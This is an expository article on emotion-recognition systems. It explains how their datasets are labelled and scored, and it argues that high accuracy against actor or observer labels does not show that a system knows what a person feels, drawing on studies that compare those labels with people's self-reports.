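# Whether Accuracy on Labelled Emotion Datasets Shows That a System Understands How a Person Feels

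## How emotion-recognition systems are built and scored

In engineering, emotion recognition is the task of assigning an emotion to a person from a picture of their face, a recording of their voice, their writing, or a combination of these. It belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with human feeling. Several companies sell ready-made emotion-recognition software, which researchers in tourism and hospitality have used as an alternative to customer questionnaires. Others want to use it to monitor drivers or spot pupils who have stopped paying attention.

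Developers and buyers judge these systems mostly by how often the output matches a label that someone attached to the recording beforehand. Scores can be very high, but whether a score of 98% means that the software knows how people feel 98 times out of 100 depends a good deal on where the labels came from and what the score counts.

### From a photograph to a score

The Warsaw Set of Emotional Facial Expression Pictures (WSEFEP), published in 2015, is a typical source of test items. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) ran eleven systems on it in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, using a procedure close to the usual one.

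Thirty people posed for the dataset, chosen from 120 applicants for their acting experience, their motivation and how actively their faces moved. Each posed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise (the "basic" emotions that most datasets use), as well as a neutral face. Outside judges rated the pictures, and the final set contains the 210 photographs on which they agreed most and which looked most intense. If a photograph shows an actor posing fear, the dataset labels it "fear", and that label is its ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when anyone scores a system on the set.

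The system first finds the face in the image and straightens it, then turns it into numbers. FaceReader, a commercial program from Noldus, locates 468 points on the face and builds a model of it. A neural network then picks one of the seven categories. If the photograph is labelled fear, an answer of fear counts as a hit and any other answer counts as a miss, so surprise is scored the same as happiness.

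A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. The researchers asked for the emotion in a single word, but the model could reply with any word, so they wrote a dictionary to translate replies into the seven categories. In that dictionary, "worried" and "suspicious" count as fear, "smug" counts as happiness, and "embarrassed", "bored" and "confused" count as neutral. Replies such as "yes" counted as errors. For video, the researchers ran each system frame by frame and used its most frequent answer for the clip.

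Systems that also use the voice work the same way with more inputs. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a design in which one network converts the cropped face video into numbers and another converts the sound. The program condenses each stream over time and passes both to a language model with the subtitles and an instruction. The language model then writes a stock opening about the character's emotional state and completes it with one or more emotion words, which the scorer compares with the label. Tests on text alone can be even simpler, with the evaluator hiding the emotion word that a writer used and asking the model to supply it.

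### Where the labels come from

The labels in WSEFEP, a posed dataset, start as instructions to actors, and judges' ratings are then used to check them. Makers of such datasets usually publish the results of this check. The *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database*, which has 271 people posing happy and neutral faces, reports the proportion of raters who chose the posed expression for each of 805 photographs.

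Some datasets record actors performing dialogue rather than just holding a facial expression. The best-known is IEMOCAP (2008), which contains about twelve hours of ten actors playing scenes together. Other people then rated the recordings for emotion.

Collecting material from the web is a cheaper way to get a lot of it. AffectNet (2017), for example, has more than 287,000 training images of faces, labelled by annotators who saw only the picture. Nobody can go back and ask the target person, the one whose emotion is in question, what they were feeling.

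In a self-report dataset, the people being recorded label their own feelings. For MAHNOB-HCI (2012), 27 people watched 20 videos while cameras and body sensors recorded them. They rated their own state from 1 to 9 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it was) and for activation, which many papers call "arousal" (how calm or excited they were).

A label such as "fear" can record what a person was told to express, what an onlooker judged them to feel, or what they reported feeling, and it looks the same in a data file whichever it records. Onlookers supply most labels. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 datasets with valence and activation ratings. Outside observers alone supplied the ratings in 13 of these, participants alone in six, and both in the other six.

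Some recent datasets show no real people, so nobody pictured felt any emotion. EmoNet-Face-HQ consists of 2,500 portraits made by image generators. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, and a model can still be scored on how well it reproduces these ratings.

### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy is the share of items for which the system's output matches the label. It is simple to understand but can easily be inflated, as a small confusion matrix with invented figures shows. The rows are the clips' labels, and the columns are the system's outputs.

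| Label | Answer: happiness | Answer: fear | Answer: surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 68 | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| Fear | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Surprise | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The matches lie on the diagonal and add up to 68 + 6 + 8 = 82 out of 100, so accuracy is 82%. A program that answered "happiness" every time would get 70%.

Recall is the share of clips in one row that the system labelled correctly. It is 97% for happiness (68 of 70 clips), 80% for surprise and only 30% for fear. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the plain mean of these, here 69%, so fear counts as much as happiness. The always-happy program has a UAR of 33%. Papers often also report weighted average recall, which weights each category by its number of items and is therefore the same as ordinary accuracy.

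Precision looks at one column. The system answered "surprise" 22 times and was right 8 times, a precision of 36%. The F1 score combines precision and recall for a category:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For surprise that comes to 0.50, for fear 0.44 and for happiness 0.96. Their mean, macro-F1, is 0.64.

The pattern in the matrix is taken from real results. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five expression models on photographs of children. On the largest set, the models on average classified fear as surprise 56% of the time and as fear 38% of the time. On another set, one of the five had an accuracy of 67% and a macro-F1 of 0.46. On a set of spontaneous video clips, the five models scored between 30% and 42%, while answering "happy" every time would have scored 34%. The top score of 42% is well above the 17% expected from guessing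 evenly among six categories, but only eight points above always answering "happy".

Cohen's kappa takes chance out of the comparison. If A is the observed agreement between two sets of labels, and E is the agreement to expect from how often each side uses each category, then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

In the example, A is 0.82. E is 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.20 × 0.07 + 0.10 × 0.22, or about 0.53, because "happiness" is so common in both the labels and the program's answers. Kappa is therefore 0.61, compared with 0 for the always-happy program. When the labels are ratings on a scale, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

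Kappa compares two raters, human or machine. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, even if each rated only some of the items. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement among raters on the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings were unrelated to the items. A value of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers mainly use alpha to measure how well human raters agree before any system is tested. Agreement can be low even among experts. The four who rated EmoNet-Face-HQ reached an alpha of 0.58 for elation and −0.08 for interest.

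Ratings of valence and activation need a different measure, usually the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). With r for the ordinary correlation between outputs and labels, s₁ and s₂ for their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ for their means:

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC penalises a constant error. If a system's valence estimates are always exactly half a point above the labels, the correlation is still 1, but with a standard deviation of half a point, CCC drops to 0.67. Two models in the children's study estimate both valence and activation. On AffectNet, the better one reached a CCC of 0.68 for valence and 0.63 for activation.

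Choosing convenient test items can inflate the score under any of these formulas. The same model's widely cited accuracy of 75% on AffectNet was measured on a cleaned subset of 2,733 images. On the raw validation set of 4,000 images, its accuracy is 59%.

### How general-purpose models take the test

Until recently, almost all the systems tested were specialised models trained on labelled emotion data. *Affective computing has changed*, by Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues, describes how large general-purpose models have come to be used in the field, though they were not built for it. Specialised models still dominate the published results on the classic benchmarks. In the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), models that build on language account for 11 of 138 results and only one of 54 top-three places.

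Tests for general-purpose models tend to look more like exams. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of models with 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos. The questions are yes-or-no, multiple-choice, or requests for emotion words with no list to choose from. About half the videos concern the emotion a person shows, and the rest concern the emotion a scene would evoke in a viewer. On the perception questions about evoked emotion, GPT-5.4 scored 58% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 55%, compared with 40% for guessing. GPT-5.4's lead deserves some suspicion because it had also helped to draft the labels, which people then checked.

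Other researchers take the disagreement among annotators into account. In *Chehre* (2026), Azari, Stanley and colleagues had students act out 40 emojis on camera, transferred the movements to synthetic faces, and collected about 30 annotators' judgements per video. Agreement on the annotators' first choice of word was low, with an alpha of 0.305. The researchers scored models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on whether they picked the word that annotators rated highest. Because the annotators disagreed so much, it's hard to say how often a miss on that test is an error, so a second test checks whether a model's ratings over several runs vary in the way the annotators' ratings do.

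Scores also depend on the prompt. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined EmoNet-Face-HQ, whose creators had concluded that vision-language models do little better on average than random guessing. One of the original prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted kappa of −0.001 on the five emotions that the experts agree on most. With another prompt that gave worked examples and set no quota, the same model reached 0.432 on the same images.

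The researchers then tested eleven more models in two ways. When they took the ratings from the models' written replies, the average score was 0.425, below the 0.468 agreement between two experts. When they asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes", the average was 0.553. So the choice of method determined whether the models, on average, scored below or above the level of agreement between experts. On real photographs of posed expressions, the second method raised scores by only three percentage points on average, so the effect may be specific to fine-grained ratings.

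### A near-perfect score

Salas-Cáceres and colleagues also report strong results for FaceReader 10. It matched the label on 98.7% of stills from the Amsterdam Dynamic Facial Expression Set (ADFES), in which 22 people pose emotions, and on 96.2% of the photographs in WSEFEP (202 out of 210). These independent results are close to the 98.7% and 97.2% that Noldus, the software's maker, reports in its manual. UAR is nearly identical to accuracy on both sets, so the high averages don't conceal poor performance on any one emotion. For comparison, 119 psychology students recognised 81% of the expressions in the ADFES videos, though the software judged stills taken at the peak of each expression.

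The same software, FaceReader, matched 36.8% of the labels on RAVDESS and 14.9% on CREMA-D, two sets of video clips of actors speaking. Random guessing among CREMA-D's six categories would match about one in six, which is more than FaceReader did. Some of the drop may be specific to FaceReader, whose score fell about twice as far as the others' on RAVDESS, and perhaps to how it handled clips that the researchers had joined into one long file. But the best of the neural networks also fell from 91% on ADFES to 49% on CREMA-D. The five models that Hallmen, Kampa and André tested on children's faces similarly scored between 66% and 96% on a small posed studio set and between 49% and 64% on a larger, more varied one.

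The high score is fragile, but fragility is an engineering problem that later systems may well fix. The more interesting case is a score that stays high everywhere.

### Four premises

Even if a system matched 98.7% of the labels on any given dataset, concluding that it understands how a particular person feels would require four further premises. A score of 100% would not establish any of them either, because the score measures only how often the system's output matches the label.

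1. The label records what the person feels. The actor in the Warsaw photograph was posing fear for a camera. A perfect match with "fear" is a match with the instruction and with the judges' impression, and the felt emotion, the one the actor was actually having, may have been boredom.

2. The categories fit the states people have. FaceReader had to answer with one of seven words. If people's emotions do not sort themselves into those seven, which psychologists dispute, then even an honest label is a rough translation, and the system has learned to reproduce the translation.

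3. Average accuracy carries over to a given person. The ADFES figure pools the faces of 22 people. Someone whose face at rest looks angry could get the wrong answer every time without moving the average much, and the person using the software usually wants to know about one face.

4. Naming the emotion correctly is understanding it, or at least indicates understanding. Someone who understands that a friend is afraid generally has some idea what the friend is afraid of and what would help. The test asks for one word, and a system could supply the right word from the width of the eyes alone.

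## What an emotion label records

Suppose a researcher asks a woman to read a sentence in a surprised voice and records her. Five strangers listen to the clip and each picks an emotion from a list. Three pick joy and two pick surprise. The woman was mostly bored, because this was her fortieth sentence of the afternoon. A dataset could label the clip with the emotion she was asked to express, the one most listeners picked, or the one she mostly felt, and that choice determines whether a system that answers "joy" is marked right.

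| What the dataset stores | Question it answers | Label for this clip | The answer "joy" counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended label | What did the researcher ask for? | Surprise | Wrong |
| Observer label | What did most listeners hear? | Joy | Right |
| Self-report | What does she say she felt? | Boredom | Wrong |

The three often coincide, since frightened people tend to sound frightened. But only the last row is about her feelings, and most datasets don't have it. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* describes the feeling behind a label as "unknown" if third parties supplied the label and "unrelated" if an actor performed it. "Unrelated" may be slightly too strong, because some actors work themselves into a feeling in order to show it, but a label for the intended emotion doesn't record whether they did.

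Researchers called a match between an answer and a label "accuracy" before emotion-recognition software existed. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces the practice to the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose team in the 1960s went through 3,000 posed photographs and kept those that seemed to show one pure emotion. People in several countries then chose a label for each photograph from a list of six, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched the intended emotion. In 1992 Ekman and a group of computer scientists sketched a neural network for the same task, which would take in the pixels of a face and adjust itself until its output matched the label. Many later datasets, including AffectNet, use onlookers' answers as the correct labels, whereas Ekman's experiments tested those answers against the intended emotion.

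### Agreement and what it is about

Makers of datasets usually defend their labels by showing that the annotators agree with one another. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a label's reliability, which is how consistently annotators apply a scheme, from its "authority", which is the choice of which observation defines success: the instruction, the listeners' impression or something else. They argue that reliability, however high, doesn't settle that choice.

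Rosalind Picard writes in *Recent adventures with emotion-reading technology* (2013) that most people have difficulty telling a smile of frustration from a smile of delight in a still image. If five annotators all labelled a photograph of a frustrated smile "happy", they would agree perfectly, but the label would be wrong. A system trained on many such labels would get an excellent score for matching them while being consistently wrong about how the people in the pictures felt.

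A man may be furious and know it, while half his listeners hear anger and the other half hear disgust. Their disagreement reflects how he sounds and doesn't make his anger any less definite.

### The same clips with two answer keys

Most datasets have only one kind of label, so comparing intended labels with observer labels usually means comparing different recordings too. Giordano and colleagues avoided this by using Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of acted speech that has both. Its 431 speakers performed joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and neutrality, producing 6,902 clips, 986 for each category. Each clip then received exactly five judgements from a separate group of 829 listeners.

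Individual listeners' judgements matched the emotion the speaker meant to convey 66.4% of the time. The plurality, meaning the most common of a clip's five answers, matched it 79.1% of the time, because the other listeners often outvote one listener's mistake. The 79.1% figure therefore overstates how often a single listener hears the intended emotion.

The listeners' most common choice matched the intended label for 92% of the neutral clips but only 67% of the fearful ones. Listeners most often mixed up fear and sadness (217 clips), joy and surprise (202), and disgust and sadness (163). Poor sound explains little of this confusion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.476 for all the judgements and rose only to 0.501 when the researchers left out those that listeners had flagged for low audio quality.

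How well the plurality matches the intended label depends heavily on how the five votes fell:

| Votes | Clips | Plurality matches intended label |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four agree | 1,909 | 87% |
| Three agree | 2,070 | 66% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60% |
| Two agree, the other three all differ | 416 | 48% |

The 100% in the first row is a little odd. In about 250 clips, four of the five listeners agreed on an emotion the speaker was not aiming for, so one would expect all five to do so occasionally. Perhaps a filter removed such clips when the collection was put together. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show what the speakers felt, because they were acting. This is true even though the labels on those 1,792 clips are the cleanest in the collection, with all five listeners choosing the emotion the speaker was told to express.

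The researchers then tested how well software could reproduce each kind of label. They trained small classifiers on the numbers that three large speech models (XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM) produce for each clip, without changing the models themselves. They used 4,142 clips for training and 1,380 for testing, and no speaker appeared in both sets.

The best classifier trained and tested on intended labels reached an unweighted average recall of 0.825, compared with 0.746 for the best one trained and tested on pluralities. All 63 combinations of model, layer and classifier scored lower on pluralities than on intended labels.

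Giordano and colleagues reject the conclusion that software is better at production than at perception, because the two scores measure different things. The view that listeners' labels are simply worse is only partly right. When all five listeners agreed, classifiers trained on plurality labels matched the plurality label 92.3% of the time. They matched it 48.4% of the time on ties and 44.0% of the time on clips where the winning label had only two votes.

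In most ties, the votes must have split 2–2–1. The dataset has room for only one label, so in this study ties went to whichever emotion came first in the software's list of categories. A system that always named one of the two tied emotions, but had not learned that rule, would be right about half the time. So 48.4% may be close to the best that a sensible system could do, and the answers counted as errors on these clips are largely a result of how ties were broken.

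Classifiers trained on intended labels were also as good at predicting the label listeners chose most often as classifiers trained on that label, with an average recall of 0.739 against 0.731. The sounds that reveal which emotion a speaker was trying to perform therefore seem to be largely the ones listeners rely on. This is reassuring for predicting an audience's reaction from acted speech, but it doesn't help determine the speaker's mood.

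### Three votes for joy and two for surprise

The bored woman's clip belongs in the third row of the table. A conventional dataset would label it "joy" and omit the two votes for surprise, making it indistinguishable from a clip that all five listeners heard as joyful.

The alternative is to keep the votes as proportions, 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise, and ask the system for probabilities instead of one word. One way to score the result is the Brier score. For each emotion, take the difference between the system's probability and the share of votes, square it, and add up the squares:

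Brier score = Σ (probability given − share of votes)²

Zero is a perfect match, and lower is better. For this clip, three possible predictions come out as follows:

- Certain joy: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32
- Joy 60%, surprise 40%: 0 + 0 = 0
- Certain surprise: (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72

Ordinary accuracy would treat the first two predictions as equally correct. It can even rank a worse prediction above a better one. A system that gives joy 49% and surprise 51% has a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than one that gives joy 100%, yet accuracy marks it wrong because its top answer is surprise.

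Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on the pluralities and on the full set of votes. Training on the full set barely changed the average recall on pluralities, from 0.731 to 0.736, but improved the average Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162. The classifiers' first choices were about as good as before, but their probabilities were much closer to the spread of votes, which recall does not measure.

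Five votes are a very small sample, though. If 60% of all potential listeners would hear joy in a clip and the rest surprise, a majority of five randomly chosen listeners would still choose surprise 32% of the time. The clip's single label would then be surprise instead of joy, even if the recording and the person were the same.

Proportions in emotion labels can describe a mixture of feelings or a split among listeners. In *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) hold that real emotional states are mixtures, and compare giving a face one emotion label to having to call a cyan object either green or blue. They relabel existing photographs with a set of probabilities meant to describe the mixture. A 60/40 split among listeners does not show that the speaker felt a mixture. Everyone may have heard a blend, with some leaning one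 way, or three people may have heard pure joy and two pure surprise. The speaker may also have felt neither. The votes look the same in each case, so a system that reproduces them perfectly has matched the range of listeners' impressions, which need not resemble any mixture in the speaker.

Emozionalmente isn't unusual in how much its annotators disagree. On AffectNet, a large set of web photographs, annotators agree about 60% of the time on average, according to its makers' figures as cited by Cardia Neto and colleagues. In Chehre, a set of acted emojis, alpha was 0.305 for annotators' first choices and 0.235 for their top two. Chehre's annotators were about 20 years old on average and all came from one North American university, so a more varied group might disagree even more. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since the choices for a single video could include "surprised", "amazed"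 and "excited". But some of it is about whether an emotion is there at all. In EmoNet-Face-HQ, a set of generated portraits that experts rated from 0 to 7, one face got a 7 for relief from one psychologist, a 3 from another and a 0 from the other two.

Azari and colleagues, who made Chehre, avoid the term "emotion recognition", partly because a facial expression doesn't necessarily reflect what someone feels. They found that instructing a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone unfriendly and dominant, changed which expressions it reported. Varying these personas also brought the spread of the model's answers closer to that of the annotators. A system that does this well models how a range of observers read expressions. Stratton and Hand, in *Bridging the Gap Between Automated and Human Facial Emotion Perception*, recommend treating emotion labels as evidence, not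 truth. They want researchers to measure how uncertain each label is, allow several labels per item and collect information about the observers.

### Scores above the annotators' own agreement

When annotators agree so little, a system can agree with them more than they agree with each other. This happened when Hallmen and colleagues scored models on EmoNet-Face-HQ by the probability of "yes". All eleven models had a weighted kappa above the 0.468 between two experts, and their average was 0.553. This could be read as showing that the models see emotions in faces better than psychologists do.

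A simple model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose each expert's rating is the sum of an impression that all the experts share and a personal quirk, such as a tendency to see relief everywhere. Two experts' ratings would then differ because of both experts' quirks. A system that reported only the shared impression would differ from each expert only because of that expert's quirks, so it would agree with each expert better than another expert would.

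The size of the advantage can be worked out. Treat kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right when both sides use the rating scale in the same way, and call the agreement between two experts A. In this model, A is also the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared impression. The correlation between the shared impression and one expert's ratings is then

A / √A = √A

With A at 0.468, a perfect account of what the experts have in common would score 0.68. The eleven models average 0.553, which is better than one more expert would score but well short of 0.68.

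Averaging several experts also cancels out some of their quirks. By the same reasoning, the mean of three experts should agree with a fourth at A / √(A + (1 − A)/3), or about 0.58. Hallmen and colleagues measured 0.563. Only one of the eleven models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, significantly beat this panel of three, and six did significantly worse. The headline result also depends on adjusting the models' outputs to match how the experts use the scale. Without that adjustment, only two models significantly exceeded the agreement between two experts.

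A score above expert agreement can therefore mean that a system matches the experts' shared impression more closely than a typical expert does. That is useful, for instance to someone who would otherwise pay for a second opinion on thousands of pictures. But the shared impression can be wrong. If all four psychologists mistake a frown of concentration for anger, a system scores higher by making the same mistake. And because generated faces don't belong to real people, there was no actual feeling against which to check the experts' impressions.

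Intended labels are different because they record what the speaker was told to perform, which doesn't depend on the listeners. In the Emozionalmente study, the best classifier's recall was 82.5%. Single listeners chose the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, and the listeners' most common answer matched it 79.1% of the time, slightly below the classifier. The comparison is rough because the listeners judged the whole collection and the classifier only the test clips, and because the researchers picked the best classifier by its test score, which inflates that score. The classifier had also trained on thousands of clips from the same project. Even so, it probably identifies what the speakers were asked to perform more often than a single listener does.

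A system that beats the experts on EmoNet-Face-HQ is only closer to the middle of their opinions than individual experts are. To show that it is right about feelings more often than people are, a researcher would need an answer key that comes from the people who had the feelings.

### The case for perceived emotion

Observer labels are still appropriate for some purposes. A politician rehearsing a speech may want to know whether she sounds angry to voters, regardless of how she feels. Giordano and colleagues give similar examples. A sound archive may want to index recordings by the emotion the performers intended, while a search engine's users may want clips that most people will hear as sad. The search engine has to predict listeners' impressions, so it is fair to call those impressions ground truth.

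It matters whose impression a label records. Giordano and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of the clips and the surrounding context changed people's judgements. A system trained on the opinions of 20-year-old students predicts what such students would see, and a company that uses it on the customers of a retirement home assumes older people would see the same.

Picard, who founded the field, also claimed less than the word "recognition" suggests. In *Affective Computing* (1997), she wrote that nobody but the person in an emotional state can fully recognise it, and that most people have difficulty recognising even their own feelings. By "recognizing emotions" she meant inferring a state from someone's expressions, behaviour and situation. Her criterion of success was for a computer to do this "as well as another person", better than chance but below 100%. She later told EMBS,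 a society for biomedical engineers, "We are not detecting your feelings or your conscious experience." In her account, the technology detects signals that an underlying emotion might have altered.

On this view, the software is meant to automate the guess a human onlooker would make, so its inability to read minds is not a relevant objection. The view is stronger than it may look, because a system that always gave the same answer as an onlooker would be right about people's feelings exactly as often as the onlooker is, even if nobody had ever measured those feelings. It would meet Picard's criterion with observer labels alone.

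Real systems don't match observers' labels every time, and even a fairly high score leaves wide uncertainty about how often a system is right about the feeling. Suppose observers are right 70% of the time and a system gives the same answer as they do 80% of the time. The system could be right about the feeling as little as 50% of the time, if it differs from the observers only where they were right, or as much as 90% of the time, if it differs only where they were wrong and gives the correct answer each time.

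Matching another person's guess is also a low standard if that person is a stranger with very little information. The listeners in the Emozionalmente study heard clips that last just under four seconds on average. A friend who knew what had happened to the speaker that morning would have much more information, and matching the strangers' guesses is no evidence of matching the friend's. The 70% in the example above is invented. Finding the real figure would require asking the people in the recordings what they felt, because observer labels contain only the guesses.

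## Whether observers' labels match what the person reports

Few datasets contain both an observer's judgement and the person's own account of the same moment. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two collections of speech whose speakers had rated their own valence and activation. One is IEMOCAP, the collection of acted scenes, which has speakers' own ratings for 2,411 short segments. The other, MuSE, has 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The MuSE speakers rated their state right after each monologue, and observers rated the recordings in pieces of about 12 seconds.

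The researchers trained a speech model, WavLM, on observers' ratings of podcast clips. They compared its estimates for both collections with the observers' ratings and with the speakers' own. They also measured how well observers agreed with speakers. All the figures below are concordance correlation coefficients (CCC), where 1 is a perfect match.

| Recordings and scale | Observers and speakers | Model and observers | Model and speakers |
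|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The top row is the strongest evidence against the premise that the label records what the person feels. The model estimated observers' ratings of the MuSE speakers' excitement fairly well (0.48), but its estimates had almost no agreement with the speakers' own ratings (0.03). A better model of the observers wouldn't have helped, because the observers' average ratings agreed with the speakers' even less. The first figure is for short pieces and the second for whole monologues, but the difference in length doesn't explain the drop, because averaging the model's estimates over the pieces of each monologue gave a CCC of −0.04 with the speakers' ratings.

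Models predicted valence better, mostly because of the words speakers used. In MuSE, two language models given the transcripts reached CCCs of 0.62 and 0.64 with observers' ratings of valence, but about 0.31 with the speakers' own ratings. The highest CCC for self-reported valence across all the MuSE recordings was 0.35, from a model also trained on IEMOCAP's self-reports.

On IEMOCAP, observers and speakers agree much more. The speakers were acting, so they were trying to make the emotion visible. They also rated themselves after watching the recordings, which El-Tawil and colleagues think is the likely reason for the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people would call it introspection if you learned that you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror. Rating yourself from a video is at least partly like that, since the self-report is based largely on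 the same evidence the observers have.

### Stories that matter to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues also looked for recordings on which the models do better. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each transcript from 1 to 5 for personal significance, meaning how much the content matters to the speaker's state. They asked gpt-oss-20B, for example, whether the events were real or hypothetical.

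On the MuSE recordings with a score of 5, gpt-oss-20B's own estimates of valence had a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' self-reports. The CCC was 0.49 at a score of 4 and close to zero at 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, it was 0.7 at the top score and about 0.25 at the bottom. If this holds up, software can tell quite well how pleasant or unpleasant people feel, as long as they are talking about something that matters to them.

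This result calls for caution, partly because the same language model chose the group and made the predictions. It may have given the highest scores to the stories that were easiest for it to interpret. The researchers checked a tenth of the scores by hand, but only for obvious errors. Two of the smaller language models did not do significantly worse than gpt-oss-20B on the top group in MuSE, so the result is probably not specific to one model. However, the same stories may be easy for all of these models.

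The spread of the self-reports could matter more. People describing a holiday plan may all feel mildly pleasant, while people describing the most important events of their lives may feel wonderful or terrible. It is easier to get a high CCC in the second group even if the estimates are no closer to the truth. Suppose a system's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of e, and are unrelated to the self-reports, which have a standard deviation of s. The formula for CCC then reduces to

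CCC = 2s² / (2s² + e²)

If errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, CCC is 0.33 when the self-reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.67 when theirs is 0.2, and 0.82 when it is 0.3. A wider spread of self-reports alone could therefore produce a rise like the one in the study, even if the system got no better at reading a speaker.

El-Tawil and colleagues point out that significance and valence are barely correlated (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP), and infer that significance is more than a stand-in for strong valence. But the correlation only shows that significant stories don't lean towards one end of the valence scale. It would also be near zero if half of the most significant stories were about weddings and half about funerals. Comparing the standard deviation of the self-reports, or the average size of the errors, at each level of significance would show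 whether spread explains the result. If the errors are the same size throughout, the 0.8 shows that the system can tell people who feel wonderful from people who feel terrible, which has some value but is much easier than following smaller differences.

### Authors and their readers

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions people reported in their own social media posts with the labels given by other people and by language models. The study collected 729 posts from 123 Americans, who marked the emotions in each post on a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

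| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People less similar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The scores are averages over the emotions. Similar annotators did slightly better than dissimilar ones, and the language models did better than both because they missed fewer of the emotions on the author's list. The models' precision was the same as that of the similar annotators, so an emotion the models named was no more likely to be on the list than one a similar annotator named. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well score higher.

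Agreement was highest when the post nearly stated the writer's emotion, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". It was poor for a post that only introduced a pet dove by name, though the writer had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some of the writers' labels also looked careless, but Li and colleagues kept them because nobody else could check them.

The researchers asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, which is not quite the same as asking what they felt. The study therefore tests whether readers recover what a writer meant to convey, and its low scores are a problem even for that more modest aim.

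For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts with text and an image from 1,101 people, who labelled both the emotion an event had caused in them and the emotion they expressed when they posted about it. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. This suggests answers to Li and colleagues' question usually reflect what people felt too. The real rate of mismatch may be higher, though, because the researchers asked people to think of an event that had triggered a particular emotion and that they had posted about, and people asked this way will tend to remember posts that were about the emotion.

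Three readers annotated each of 1,440 of these posts. The average F1 between a reader and the author was 0.47, compared with 0.57 between two readers. On posts where the author had felt one emotion and expressed another, the readers' F1 was 0.25 lower, even though their task was to name the expressed emotion.

When readers mislabel a writer's emotion, they often seem to have misunderstood the event rather than the emotion. Bagdon and colleagues had writers and readers describe what had happened, and used software to rate how similar the descriptions were. The readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases with the least similar descriptions and 0.61 in the quarter with the most similar. Readers' descriptions also resembled one another more than they resembled the writer's, so readers can agree about the emotion because they share a mistaken idea of what happened.

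The scores are higher when people set out to describe their feelings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest to predict American service workers' self-rated valence and activation from what they wrote. The system, built on GPT-5, reached a correlation of 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for activation. The workers were answering the question "How are you feeling?", and nearly half of the training texts were lists of feeling words, so the system was largely converting one self-report into another. The result is useful to anyone who can ask people to write down how they feel, but it is limited evidence of how well a system can read people who haven't been asked.

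### The missing word

Researchers can also find self-reports in existing text. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected over 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion, in phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. The collection has 251 different emotion words. The researchers hid the emotion word in each post and asked 14 language models to supply it from the rest of the text.

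GPT-4o, given four similar posts as examples, had the best result, producing the writer's exact word 36% of the time. That is a harsh test, since "grateful" counts as a miss if the writer wrote "thankful". The researchers therefore also checked whether the two words had identical profiles in a dictionary that links each word to eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The profiles matched 44% of the time.

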